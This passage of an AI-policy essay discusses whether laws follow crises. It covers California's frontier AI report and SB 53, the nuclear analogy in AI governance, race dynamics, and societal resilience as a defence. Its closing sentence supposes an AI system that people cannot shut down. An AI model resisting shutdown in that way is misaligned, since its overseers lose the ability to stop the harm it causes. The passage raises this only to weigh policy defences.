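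The advice about preparation is sound, but the history behind it is selective, because researchers who start from famous rules and look back for a crisis will usually find one. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but produced only a voluntary action plan. Governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs before anyone had proved what caused the ozone hole, although the hole probably added urgency. In the case of AI, some members of Congress treated the July attack as a reason for more regulation, but no federal law had followed by early December. A small AI incident may therefore not be enough to produce a law, and one large enough to overcome every veto might be impossible to undo.

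California took the opposite approach. After his 2024 veto, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) said that evidence for policy should include modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as observed harm. It added that early choices are hard to reverse, so a state that waits for damage may lose options. Newsom signed SB 53 three months later.

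Their argument justifies acting early, but it does not settle how strong the evidence from a simulation must be before a government should stop a model. They recommended measures that produce more evidence, such as independent testing, whistleblower protection and accident reports. These measures are much easier to defend than a ban because they are worth having even if the danger turns out to be small. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, Amodei (2026) similarly described Anthropic's earlier proposals as steps to "preserve optionality" and "tee up a fast reaction in the future", and admitted that they were not enough.

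AI policy writers compare AI to nuclear weapons more often than to anything else. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on the comparison. Critics say the two technologies differ too much: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and software is much harder to detect than uranium. Hatz accepts these differences but defends the comparison because learning which policies would fail for AI is also useful.

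The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as a way to lock in America's lead. Negotiators of a Manchester Compact would face the same suspicion if its limits took effect while American companies were ahead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than 20 years later, when the superpowers could destroy each other and both had something to gain from restraint. Hatz also describes a model of technology races in which spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging rivals to deploy less mature systems sooner.

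Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, focus on the society that uses AI models rather than on the models, and call societal resilience the most neglected defence. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will come more slowly because people and organisations take time to adapt. Their view is compatible with the California report, of which Bommasani was a lead writer. Resilience, like the general capabilities that would have helped Britain against any new virus, does not depend on predicting the threat correctly. A hospital that can work without its computers for a week is safer from an AI agent, a criminal gang and a faulty update. Resilience helps much less against a system that people cannot shut down, because recovery can begin only once the harm has stopped.
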